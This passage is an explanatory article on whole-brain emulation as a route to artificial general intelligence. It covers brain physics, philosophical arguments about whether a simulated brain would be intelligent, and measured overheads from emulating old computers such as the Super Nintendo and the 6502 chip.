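# Whole-brain emulation as a route to general intelligence: the argument from brain physics and the cost of running a brain on a computer

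## What whole-brain emulation is and why AI forecasters consider it

Whole-brain emulation, informally called "mind uploading", is a proposed technology in which a computer model reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. The level of detail is a choice made by the modeller. Nobody has yet built an emulation that specialists accept as complete, even of a worm's brain. AI forecasters consider the technology because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence. A working emulation of one would presumably be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the range of intellectual work that humans do.

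J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that people would replace their brain cells piece by piece with synthetic parts, and Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical analysis of emulation in 1989. The standard reference is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a "roadmap" that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007 and was presented as a first draft. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review what has changed since the roadmap and estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

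### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when those signals push its voltage past a threshold. The spike travels down a thin fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Neuroscientists think brains store much of what they learn through these changes.

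The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain comes from counts of four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, showed that those four, all from men, support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count he could find, of five women's brains, gives 61 to 73 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of synapses at 100 to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15). Synapses add more uncertainty than neurons to estimates of the computing an emulation would need, because the synapse estimates differ by a factor of ten and the neuron estimates by a factor of 1.6 at most. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the brain also has about 84 billion other cells, mostly supporting cells called glia. Whether an emulation must include them is an open question.

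The brain is slow and uses little power by the standards of computers. Neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus typically average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, and perhaps 10 to 20 during a task. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the whole brain's energy use at about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, while *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 15 watts.

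### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished "simulation" from "emulation", two words people often use interchangeably, and most of the field has kept their distinction. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes.

They also gave a formal version. Suppose a system has an internal state x(t) and receives an input I. A rule f determines its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g determines its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). Suppose a program has its own state X and rules F and G. The program simulates the system if, given the same inputs and a matching starting state, its outputs stay within some tolerance of O(t). It emulates the system only if F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one matching of their states. This condition excludes a program that gets the right outputs because somebody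 chose a convenient G.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on one person's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions well on subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the internal state of its author's brain, since a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

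Even a good emulation would not match the original brain moment by moment, because as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original brain might have done under the same noise.

A dispute in March 2026 was about this distinction. The company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed and fed, directed by a model based on a real fly's wiring, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the virtual body already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on and off. Random signals fed into the same body could also have produced movements that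 looked like a fly's. The foundation, which promotes emulation research, wants anyone claiming an upload to show that activity inside the model matches activity inside a living fly.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that also retains a specific person's memories and skills. They leave aside whether either would be conscious. The first, generic kind would be enough for AGI, so AI forecasts need not assume that a particular person can be copied. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects early emulations to be generic because their builders will have to pool data from many brains.

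### Scan, translate, run

To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope because the thinnest nerve fibres measure 50 nanometres or less. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe the largest so far, a male fruit fly's, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and say that mapping a human brain is not yet possible. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and the images fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

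Translation turns the images into a working model. Software aligns the slices, follows each neuron from one slice to the next and marks the synapses, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. Each neuron then becomes a set of equations with adjustable numbers, or parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell needs to recover after a spike. Schons gives 100 to 10,000 parameters for a fairly simple neuron model. Electron microscopes show shapes and connections but little of the chemistry that determines these parameters, and inferring them from structure alone is an unsolved problem. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording activity in living brains as a separate capability, needed both to set the parameters and to check the result. For example, researchers published a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and computers of that decade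 could have run a simple model of that size, but there are still no good models of the worm. Schons blames the lack of data, because the best recordings cover about half the neurons, in worms that cannot move.

Running the model means updating every neuron and synapse at each time step, on a computer with enough memory to store them and enough internal bandwidth to carry the spikes between them. The model also needs sensory input and a body to control. Sandberg and Bostrom's requirements include either a simulated body in a simulated environment or a robot.

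### How much detail

What the scan must capture depends on what the model must contain. The roadmap describes eleven levels of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 onward, each level keeps what the previous level represents and adds finer detail.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
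| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the cell membrane |
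| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures lie inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

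Models at level 4 mostly use point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit. Level 5 requires compartment models, which divide the cell into many linked pieces of membrane.

Modelling the brain in finer detail takes more computing power but less theory about how the brain works. The basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, but simulating every molecule in a brain would take an enormous computer. A model of whole brain regions would need relatively little computing power, but it would also need a theory of what each region does, which nobody has.

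A level is detailed enough if a modeller can replace everything beneath it with a summary and still get the larger behaviour right. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation. Lasers have it, so physicists can predict how the light grows and decays without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence at every level.

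An informal poll at the 2007 workshop settled on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about the higher levels, and two suspected that early emulations would need elements from level 8 or 9. These were expert opinions, and later experiments have not resolved the question. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary as one of the central open questions.

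### Host, guest, overhead and slowdown

The vocabulary for the cost of emulation comes from programs that imitate old computers. The Carboncopies Foundation gives the example of the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s whose games still run, unmodified, on a modern laptop with the right emulator. The laptop is the host and the Commodore is the guest. For each step of the game, the emulator must read the old instruction, work out what the old processor would have done with it and update a record of the old machine's memory. Suppose this takes 20 laptop operations. The overhead is then 20. A laptop is thousands of times faster than a Commodore 64, so the game runs at full speed anyway. On a host no faster than the guest, one second of play would take 20 seconds, a slowdown of 20. In general,

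slowdown = (guest operations per second × overhead) ÷ host operations per second,

provided that nothing except the operations themselves holds the host up.

The emulator does not model the electric currents in the Commodore's chips. Doing so would take far more computation and would not improve the games. Brain modellers face the same choice of level, but unlike them, the Commodore's designers knew which level mattered because they had built the machine around it.

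Computing power for brain models is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom used this unit to estimate computing demands at different levels of their ladder. It does not account for the time that messages take to pass between processors. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a much simplified model of 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors, and Schons reports that it ran at 1/120th of natural speed. Message passing was the main cause of the slowdown.

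### Why forecasters took it up

Forecasting AGI is difficult because there is no agreed theory of intelligence, and so no way to say how much work remains. Sandberg and Bostrom complained in 2008 that AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". Emulation seemed to have such a metric. On their hypothesis, a builder needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but does not need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. If the parts and rules are right, intelligence should emerge even if nobody understands how.

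Emulation thus appears to replace an unsolved problem of theory with problems of measurement and computing power, which have trends that a forecaster can extend. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the demands of each level on the ladder, projected the price of microscopes and processors, and worked out the earliest year in which a given budget would meet those demands. Forecasters also had an economic reason to consider emulation. A working emulation could be copied like any other software, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued as early as 1994 that copyable minds capable of human jobs would transform the economy.

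Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation still requires some understanding of brain function, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result. They also say that computing power is the easiest ingredient to forecast, because a mass market drives it, while reading a neuron's properties from images is among the hardest, because few people work on it and little money goes into it. A forecast based only on computing trends therefore estimates when the hardware might be affordable, and the example of the worm suggests that the necessary data can arrive much later.

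The proposal raises three questions. Must a sufficiently detailed model of a brain be as intelligent as the brain? How much computing power would it take to run one on ordinary computers, which work very differently from brains? How much less would it take if researchers understood what a piece of brain computes and could program that directly, without copying its cells?

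## The argument that a detailed enough simulation must be intelligent

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a compact version of the argument that emulating a brain would produce an intelligent machine. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.
4. So, unless something stops people from using this ability, there will be AI before long.

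Chalmers uses "machine" to mean any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws, so a heart or a liver is a machine. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. The things that might stop people are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers takes the term "emulation" from Sandberg and Bostrom and requires an emulation to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour.

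This last requirement makes the third premise close to true by definition, because a model that failed to behave like a person would not count as an emulation. The harder premise to defend is the second, that people will be able to build an emulation.

### Possible, feasible and cheap

Chalmers's premises support the conclusion that AGI is possible, but not that emulation is a feasible way to reach it or a cheap one. People often confuse these three conclusions.

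Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that people will be able to emulate a brain. The first is that computers can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of a machine's microscopic physics amounts to emulating the machine. This argument sets no limit on the size of the computer or the length of the calculation, and it assumes that somebody has already measured the brain's starting state. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded in 2008 that a brain's activity might be computable but not feasible to compute. The second reason is that biologists understand and simulate living systems better every decade, with no sign of a limit. The strength of this extrapolation depends on evidence about microscopes, data and processors. Chalmers himself doubted that success was near, and he had the impression that most neuroscientists found emulation-based forecasts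 too optimistic.

None of the premises concerns the resources a simulation would need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a physical system can be intelligent on little power, but a computer of a very different design may need far more energy to imitate the brain.

The argument does not show that an emulation would be more intelligent than a human. Chalmers points out that making an emulation more accurate does not make it any cleverer than the brain it copies, although faster hardware or deliberate changes to the emulation might.

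### Whether a computer can calculate what a brain does

Few scientists dispute that the brain is a machine in Chalmers's broad sense. Anyone who did would have to hold that a non-physical mind changes what neurons do. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong form of it.

A brain could still be a machine that no computer can simulate. The usual standard for what computers can do is the Turing machine, an idealised device that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. An ordinary computer with enough memory can calculate anything a Turing machine can. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church put forward in 1936, is that a Turing machine can work out anything a human clerk could by following rules by rote. The thesis implies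 nothing about brains or other physical objects. Jack Copeland named the mistake of inferring from it that a Turing machine can simulate any mechanical mind the "Church–Turing fallacy". *Computationalism Church Turing Thesis Church Turing Fallacy* suggests that the computer pioneer John von Neumann may have been the first to make this mistake.

The emulation argument therefore needs a separate thesis about physics. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three that go by the name "physical Church–Turing thesis":

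| Version | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computer computes |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including whether the solar system will stay stable for ever |

Emulation needs the bold version. The modest version would not cover the brain if the brain turned out not to be a computer. The super-bold version is stronger than necessary, because an emulation only has to compute what the brain does next, repeatedly, for a limited time. A physicist who replied to a 2009 post on brain emulation in The New Atlantis illustrated the bold version with a jet engine, which is not a Turing machine but can still be simulated on a computer.

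Continuous quantities pose one challenge to the bold thesis. The voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value in a range, and most such values have infinitely many digits that no program could generate. Copeland and Shagrir answer that a simulation needs only approximations. To add two voltages to within a millionth of a volt, a program can round each to the nearest millionth. More generally, a program can compute a function of continuous quantities if it can make the output as accurate as required and can work out in advance how accurate the input must be.

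The known laws of physics mostly yield computable functions. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an exception in 1981, when they proved that the wave equation can produce uncomputable results from computable starting conditions. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that their starting conditions are too complicated to arise naturally, and that physics is only ever accurate to a few decimal places anyway.

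True randomness also challenges the bold thesis. Church proved in 1940 that no program can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence, so the thesis fails if some physical system can produce random bits without end. This matters little for emulation, because a brain lives for a finite time and its emulator could store a long enough list of random numbers beforehand. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines emulations that use such a list.

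Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether the bold thesis is true, but that there is no decisive evidence against it. One counterexample they discuss is a computer that exploits the distortion of time near a huge rotating black hole. The emulation argument would fail only if the thesis failed in brain tissue.

### Penrose and the quantum brain

The mathematician Roger Penrose believes that the argument fails because no computer can simulate everything the brain does. He starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A mathematician who knows that the rules are sound, meaning that they never prove anything false, can see that this statement is true. Penrose infers that mathematicians do not find truths by following any set of rules they could know to be sound, and that something in their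 brains goes beyond computation.

Turing's 1948 summary of the argument from Gödel's theorem includes the condition that the machine must never give a wrong answer. Mathematicians sometimes give wrong answers, and an emulation of one would too, so it would not be the infallible procedure that the theorem is about.

Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, think the main problem with Penrose's reasoning is that it would rule out every physical account of the mind, including the kind he wants. Turing had described "oracle machines", imaginary computers with an extra ability that no program can supply, such as telling whether any given program will ever stop. More powerful oracle machines could answer the same question about the weaker ones, and so on without end. Penrose's reasoning applies equally well at every level, so whatever physical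 system someone proposes as the mind, the reasoning implies that the mind is something else. Penrose noticed the problem in 1994, and Copeland and colleagues find no solution to it in his later work. They think the claim that brains do something uncomputable needs better support than this, but they still regard it as an open empirical question.

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff also propose that the uncomputable process happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions, quantum states that combine two shapes. Gravity then makes the superpositions collapse, under laws that physicists have yet to discover. However, superpositions are fragile. When surrounding particles bump into a system in a way that depends on its state, the system loses its quantum behaviour, a process called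 decoherence. A superposition in the brain can influence thought only if it survives for about as long as a brain process takes.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long it would survive. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have all those ions on both sides at once, and a single collision with a water molecule is enough to fix the position of an ion. If each of N ions has Λ collisions a second, the superposition lasts for about

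τ ≈ 1 ÷ (N × Λ).

τ is 10^-20 seconds when N is 10^6 and Λ is about 10^14. Tegmark calculated 10^-13 seconds for a travelling pulse of charge in a microtubule. The relevant brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. He concluded that the parts of the brain involved in thinking behave classically, and that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating them by conventional means.

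Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. He had assumed a pulse in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In the Penrose–Hameroff theory, atomic nuclei inside a protein shift by about their own width, which is some ten million times less. This and other corrections raised the estimated lifetime of a superposition in microtubules to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds. If a gel around the microtubules keeps the nearby water in order, the estimate rises to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds, which would be long enough to matter. Hagan and colleagues agreed with Tegmark about superpositions of a neuron firing and resting.

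*Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) covers studies of superradiance, a quantum effect that strengthens light emission, in microtubule proteins. This optical effect is far from evidence that brains use it to compute, and *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) reports that the link between microtubules and the working of the whole brain is still poorly understood.

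The dispute over decoherence is more about how much computation emulation would take than about whether it is possible. Even if microtubules held superpositions for a tenth of a second and brains used them, present quantum mechanics implies that an ordinary computer could still calculate the result. The time required might grow exponentially with the number of proteins, so the builders would probably want a quantum computer. Only Penrose's undiscovered laws would make the brain impossible to compute. Chalmers replies that even then, engineers could build an artificial system that used the same laws. He thereby defends the possibility of AGI but gives up the claim that an ordinary computer could run a brain.

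### Chaos and noise

Chaos quickly stops an emulation from matching its original moment by moment. If an error in the model's starting state doubles at every step, it is about a thousand times larger after 10 steps and about a million billion times larger after 50. Halving the initial error delays the divergence by only one step, so no model could track a chaotic brain for long, however good the scan.

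A brain returned to its state of an hour ago would not repeat the same activity either. Heat keeps its molecules in random motion, so the channels in a neuron's membrane open and close unpredictably and synapses sometimes fail to release their chemicals. The person would be no less intelligent even though the brain's activity differed, so an emulation only needs to produce activity typical of that brain. Similarly, a weather model's output diverges from the actual weather within a few weeks, but the model can go on producing plausible weather for as long as it runs.

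Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. This limit also determines how precise the arithmetic must be, since digits far below the level of the noise make no practical difference.

The noise argument works only for errors that, like noise, are small, random and independent. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong synapses, and the model gets the strength of each one wrong by about 5 per cent. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's total input is off by about 5 ÷ √10,000, or 0.05 per cent. If the model instead makes every synapse 5 per cent too strong, nothing cancels and the total is off by the full 5 per cent. A bias like that across a whole brain might produce activity more like a seizure than like thought.

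The New Atlantis post raised a similar worry that low-level approximations might not cancel out as noise but might add up, as when a processor makes small mistakes at a regular rate. Leaving out an entire mechanism, such as a chemical signal that slowly changes how readily neurons fire, is more like a bias than like noise, so the brain's tolerance of random disturbance is no evidence that it would tolerate such an omission.

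### Whether a simulated brain thinks

The best-known objection to the premise that an emulation would be an AI comes from the philosopher John Searle. In a 1980 paper, he imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person doesn't understand the conversation, and Searle argued that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Some of his critics asked what would follow if the program reproduced the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, an objection Searle called the "brain simulator reply."

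Searle answered with a thought experiment that replaces the computer with water pipes. A man opens and closes valves in a network laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons, and the network produces correct answers in Chinese. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but lacks whatever power real neurons have to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

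The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* applies the same thought to AGI, using the example of a pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator and is still in Melbourne afterward. Its author, an engineer and neuroscientist, would rather build artificial brain tissue that uses the brain's actual physics, including its electromagnetic fields.

Whether a simulation of something is also an instance of it depends on what the thing is. A simulated storm can't make anyone wet, because it has no water. But a chess program makes real moves, which can beat a human opponent, and if an emulated engineer designed a bridge, builders could build it. Similarly, an autopilot consists largely of calculations, yet it steers a real aircraft once someone connects it to the controls. For forecasting AGI, intelligence is like steering or playing chess, because people judge it by its output.

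Chalmers explicitly defines intelligence, for his argument, in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He says a system that produced apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious or "truly" intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block objected to purely behavioural standards with the example of a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table of stored conversations. By such a standard, that machine would be intelligent. An emulation is much less open to this objection, because it has to reproduce the causes of the brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour.

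Whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate question. Chalmers thinks that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the important internal aspects of a mind. Kent replies that consciousness might depend on the physical material as well as its organisation, and that nobody has firm facts about it. The emulation argument does not depend on the answer unless consciousness affects behaviour in a way that a computer cannot copy. In that case, the emulation would not behave like the brain and so would fail as an emulation. Chalmers sees little reason to expect such an effect, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

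### Senses, hormones and a body

The embodiment objection is that a brain without a body might not function at all. A living brain constantly receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin, muscles and gut, and each movement changes what the senses pick up next. Hormones in the blood also alter how neurons respond. An emulation that reproduced every neuron correctly but left all of this out might resemble a brain in a coma or a delirium.

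People who are blind, deaf or paralysed from the neck down are as intelligent as anyone else, so a brain can be intelligent without several of its usual connections. But these people still have blood, hormones and their remaining senses, so their cases do not show that a brain could stay intelligent if it lost everything at once.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation should include the whole body and nervous system or only the brain. In their outline, a simulated body must turn the brain's neural activity into speech or movement, and turn light and sound into signals the brain can use. It must also supply chemical messengers such as hormones and neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids), and the exchange between brain and body must let the brain change with experience, as a living one does. Modellers have begun to attach models of worm and fly brains to simulated bodies,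 but Zanichelli and colleagues report that this is not yet standard practice and that most models omit neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of how neurons respond.

Speed also matters if the emulation controls a robot. With a brain as slow as the Fudan model, the robot would wait two minutes for each second of thought and would fall over long before it could correct its balance. A simulated body avoids this problem because it can be slowed to match the brain. The emulation could then work on a mathematical proof, but anyone talking to it would wait a long time for each reply.

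An emulation might also need company. Kent observes that a human life in complete isolation would probably be miserable, and he asks whether anyone could simulate convincing companions without simulating whole people. An emulation that ran at close to normal speed could talk to real people.

The embodiment objection does not refute the argument in principle, because the body is also a physical system, and the "machine" in the first premise can include whatever parts of it the brain depends on. Including them requires more measurement and computation. How much more depends on how simple the substitutes for those parts can be. If the brain responds only to the level of a hormone in the blood, a formula for that level might replace the gland that makes the hormone, but someone would have to test this for each hormone.

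### Which level of detail is enough

The argument from physics is most secure for the most detailed models on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, which leave out almost nothing but would need an impractically large computer. A model of whole neurons omits most of what goes on inside a cell, and no general principle guarantees that the omissions are harmless. Kent notes that emulation requires a finite set of features that accounts for all human behaviour. Scientists do not know whether neurons and synapses are that set.

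The New Atlantis post illustrates the difficulty with two Turing machines, one that stores its symbols magnetically on a tape and another that stores them as colours painted on paper. Both tapes have colour and magnetic properties, but colour matters only in the second machine, and an observer can tell this only by knowing how each machine represents its symbols. Neuroscientists do not know this about the brain. Besides glia, Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, ion concentrations and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) among the things that could prove necessary, and they expect that only modelling and experiment will settle which of them are.

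A failed model could not refute the claim that some level of detail is enough, because defenders could always say the model was too coarse. The claim that a particular level is enough is easier to test. Suppose a model of spiking point neurons, which is level 4 of the ladder, matched an animal's recorded brain activity only after its builders added the chemistry of level 6. That would be evidence against the claim that level 4 is enough.

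## What it costs to imitate one computer on another

Nobody can measure the overhead of a brain emulation yet, because no finished emulation exists. But programmers have been imitating old computers on new ones for decades and have measured the overhead at several levels of detail.

### What theory predicts

Turing's 1936 paper described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine and imitates it. It always reaches the same result as the machine it imitates, but how long it takes depends on how the two machines differ.

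Suppose the guest has several tapes, each with its own head for reading and writing, and the host has only one. The host must store the contents of all the guest's tapes on its single tape, and to imitate one step it must visit the position of every guest head. After T steps these positions can be about T squares apart, so imitating all T steps can take the host on the order of T² steps, and a guest calculation of a million steps might take the host a trillion.

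In 1966 F. C. Hennie and R. E. Stearns proved that a host with two tapes can imitate T steps of a guest in on the order of T log T steps, however many tapes the guest has. Their host keeps its head near one spot and slides the guest's symbols past it, using the second tape to carry them. Sliding a whole tape at every step would be as slow as walking along it, so the host divides the tape into blocks that double in size with distance from the head (1, 2, 4, 8 squares and so on) and leaves some empty space in them. Most movements then disturb only the small blocks nearest the head. A block of 1,024 squares needs rearranging about once in 1,024 steps, and this takes time proportional to 1,024, so each size of block adds about the same average number of steps per guest step. A calculation of T steps involves about log₂ T sizes, or 20 for a million steps, so the host needs some constant times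 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

All the parts of a brain work at once, while a single processor core works more or less one step at a time. This difference slows imitation more than a missing tape does. If a guest has p parts that change together and the host updates them one at a time, each guest step takes at least p host steps, unless the host can skip parts that stay the same. A host with q processors can at best divide that number of steps by q. For example, a 4 GHz processor has 4 million clock cycles in a millisecond. If it had to update 86 billion neurons every millisecond and needed only one cycle for each, it would still run more than 20,000 times too slowly.

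These results leave out constant factors, which can run to thousands in practice. Only measurements can supply them.

### Translating instructions

A processor's instruction set is the list of commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. The manufacturer publishes the list, and every program for the processor consists of these commands. The emulators that need the least computing power, such as the Commodore 64 emulator described earlier, work at the level of these commands.

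Fabrice Bellard measured the overhead of one such emulator in *QEMU, a Fast and Portable Dynamic Translator* (2005). QEMU translates each block of guest instructions into host instructions the first time it reaches the block, then reuses the translation. Bellard ran programs for a standard PC processor on a processor of the same family, so none of the overhead came from a difference in instruction sets. Programs that worked with whole numbers ran about 4 times slower under QEMU than directly on the processor, and programs that worked with decimals ran about 10 times slower. Programs slowed by another factor of 2 when QEMU also imitated the PC's memory management. QEMU was still about 30 times faster than Bochs, an older PC emulator.

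Even with such overheads, instruction-level emulators often run old software much faster than the original machine did (Wojtowicz, *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, 2015).

### The Super Nintendo

A more exact imitation takes more computation. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, had a main processor that ran at about 3 MHz, or 3 million clock cycles a second. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 25 MHz PCs of the 1990s could run its games well enough, with patches for particular games and some wrong pixels. In 2011 a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make it keep up with the console on a 3 GHz PC, which ran 120 times as many clock cycles a second as the 25 MHz PCs.

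Part of the extra work is synchronizing the console's chips. The main processor, the sound processor and the video chips ran at the same time and affected one another. According to mGBA's *emulation accuracy* (2017), an article from the makers of another emulator, software has to imitate one chip for a moment, store its half-finished operation, switch to the next chip and come back later.

The faithful emulator was bsnes. In *State of Emulation II* (near.sh, 2007), its programmer, byuu, gave figures for the time spent switching between simulated chips. The main processor and the sound processor could drift some way out of step without harm, so bsnes switched between them only about 20,000 times for each second of play. The video chips were much more closely tied to the main processor, so drawing the picture dot by dot would have required over ten million switches for each second of play.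 On a mid-range PC of the time, those switches alone would have taken more than 1.2 seconds. In 2007 bsnes therefore drew a whole line at once.

The figure of 120 only roughly measures how much more computation accuracy requires. A 3 GHz processor from 2011 did more in each clock cycle than a 25 MHz processor from the 1990s, so the true difference in computation was larger. But byuu wrote the code to be readable, so that it would document how the console worked, and mGBA's developer thinks somebody could write a much faster emulator without giving up much accuracy.

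The 2014 user guide to higan, the later name of bsnes, contains a better-controlled comparison. On one 4.4 GHz PC, the same game ran at about 135 frames a second in the most accurate mode, 295 in a middle mode and 495 in the fastest. The console itself ran at about 60 frames a second. The most accurate mode therefore took 3.7 times as much processor time per frame as the fastest. But the guide claims that even the fastest mode was slightly more accurate than any rival emulator, so the comparison leaves out the much less accurate emulators that ran on 25 MHz machines.

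By 2007 byuu had come to believe that early gains in accuracy take few resources but later ones take prohibitively many. bsnes then ran every commercial game without a known bug, except those with extra processors in their cartridges. In byuu's estimate, the next step, dot-by-dot video, would need about ten times the computing power and fix no games. Another article on near.sh describes two weeks of tests on an effect that changed the console's timing by at most 0.0012 per cent.

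### The 6502, transistor by transistor

The MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple II and many other early home computers, has about 3,500 transistors and usually ran at 1 or 2 MHz. The Visual6502 project photographed the layers of a real chip, traced its transistors and wires, and in 2010 released a simulation of the whole circuit. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later tried out the methods of neuroscience on the 6502.

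The simulation treats each transistor as a switch and each wire as high, low or floating. Whenever the clock signal changes, the program finds the wires joined through closed switches, gives each group of joined wires a common value and checks which other switches this value opens or closes. It repeats this until nothing changes, which takes 10 to 18 rounds according to Wojtowicz. One clock cycle involves hundreds of these groups, most with only one to three wires.

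Michael Steil's *perfect6502* uses this method in highly optimised code and matches the chip's behaviour to the half-cycle. On a high-end processor of 2020, it reaches 1/30 of the speed of a 1 MHz chip, or about 33,000 guest cycles a second. If the host runs at 4 GHz, the overhead is

4,000,000,000 ÷ 33,000 ≈ 120,000 host cycles per guest cycle.

That is about 34 host cycles for each of the 3,500 transistors, which is not many. The total is so large mainly because the host has to simulate one after another transistors that work simultaneously.

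The Super Nintendo allows a rough comparison with instruction-level emulation, because its main processor descended from the 6502. A 25 MHz PC had about 8 clock cycles available for each cycle of that processor, and these had to cover sound and pictures too. Simulating transistors therefore takes something like 15,000 times more computation than carrying out instructions. The host computers are more than two decades apart, so only the order of magnitude means much.

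How fast an imitation runs also depends on the programmer's skill. The speeds below come from NESdev Wiki's *6502*, Wojtowicz and Steil. All but the last are for software that simulates the same transistors.

| Imitation of the 6502 | Guest cycles per second |
|---|---|
| In a web browser, with an animation of the chip (2010) | 1 |
| In Python, with faster graphics | 55 |
| In a web browser, without the animation (2011) | 250 |
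| In C (2010) | 1,000 |
| In Java, before and after optimisation (2015) | 900 and 3,200–3,500 |
| *perfect6502*, in C, on a 2020 processor | 33,000 |
| On a reconfigurable chip (2011) | 1,000,000 |

The two C programs are ten years apart and differ by a factor of 33. Processor clock speeds rose little in those years, so most of the gain must have come from better code and from processors that do more per cycle. An early brain simulation could be a similarly poor guide to how much computing a mature one would need.

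### Changing the host

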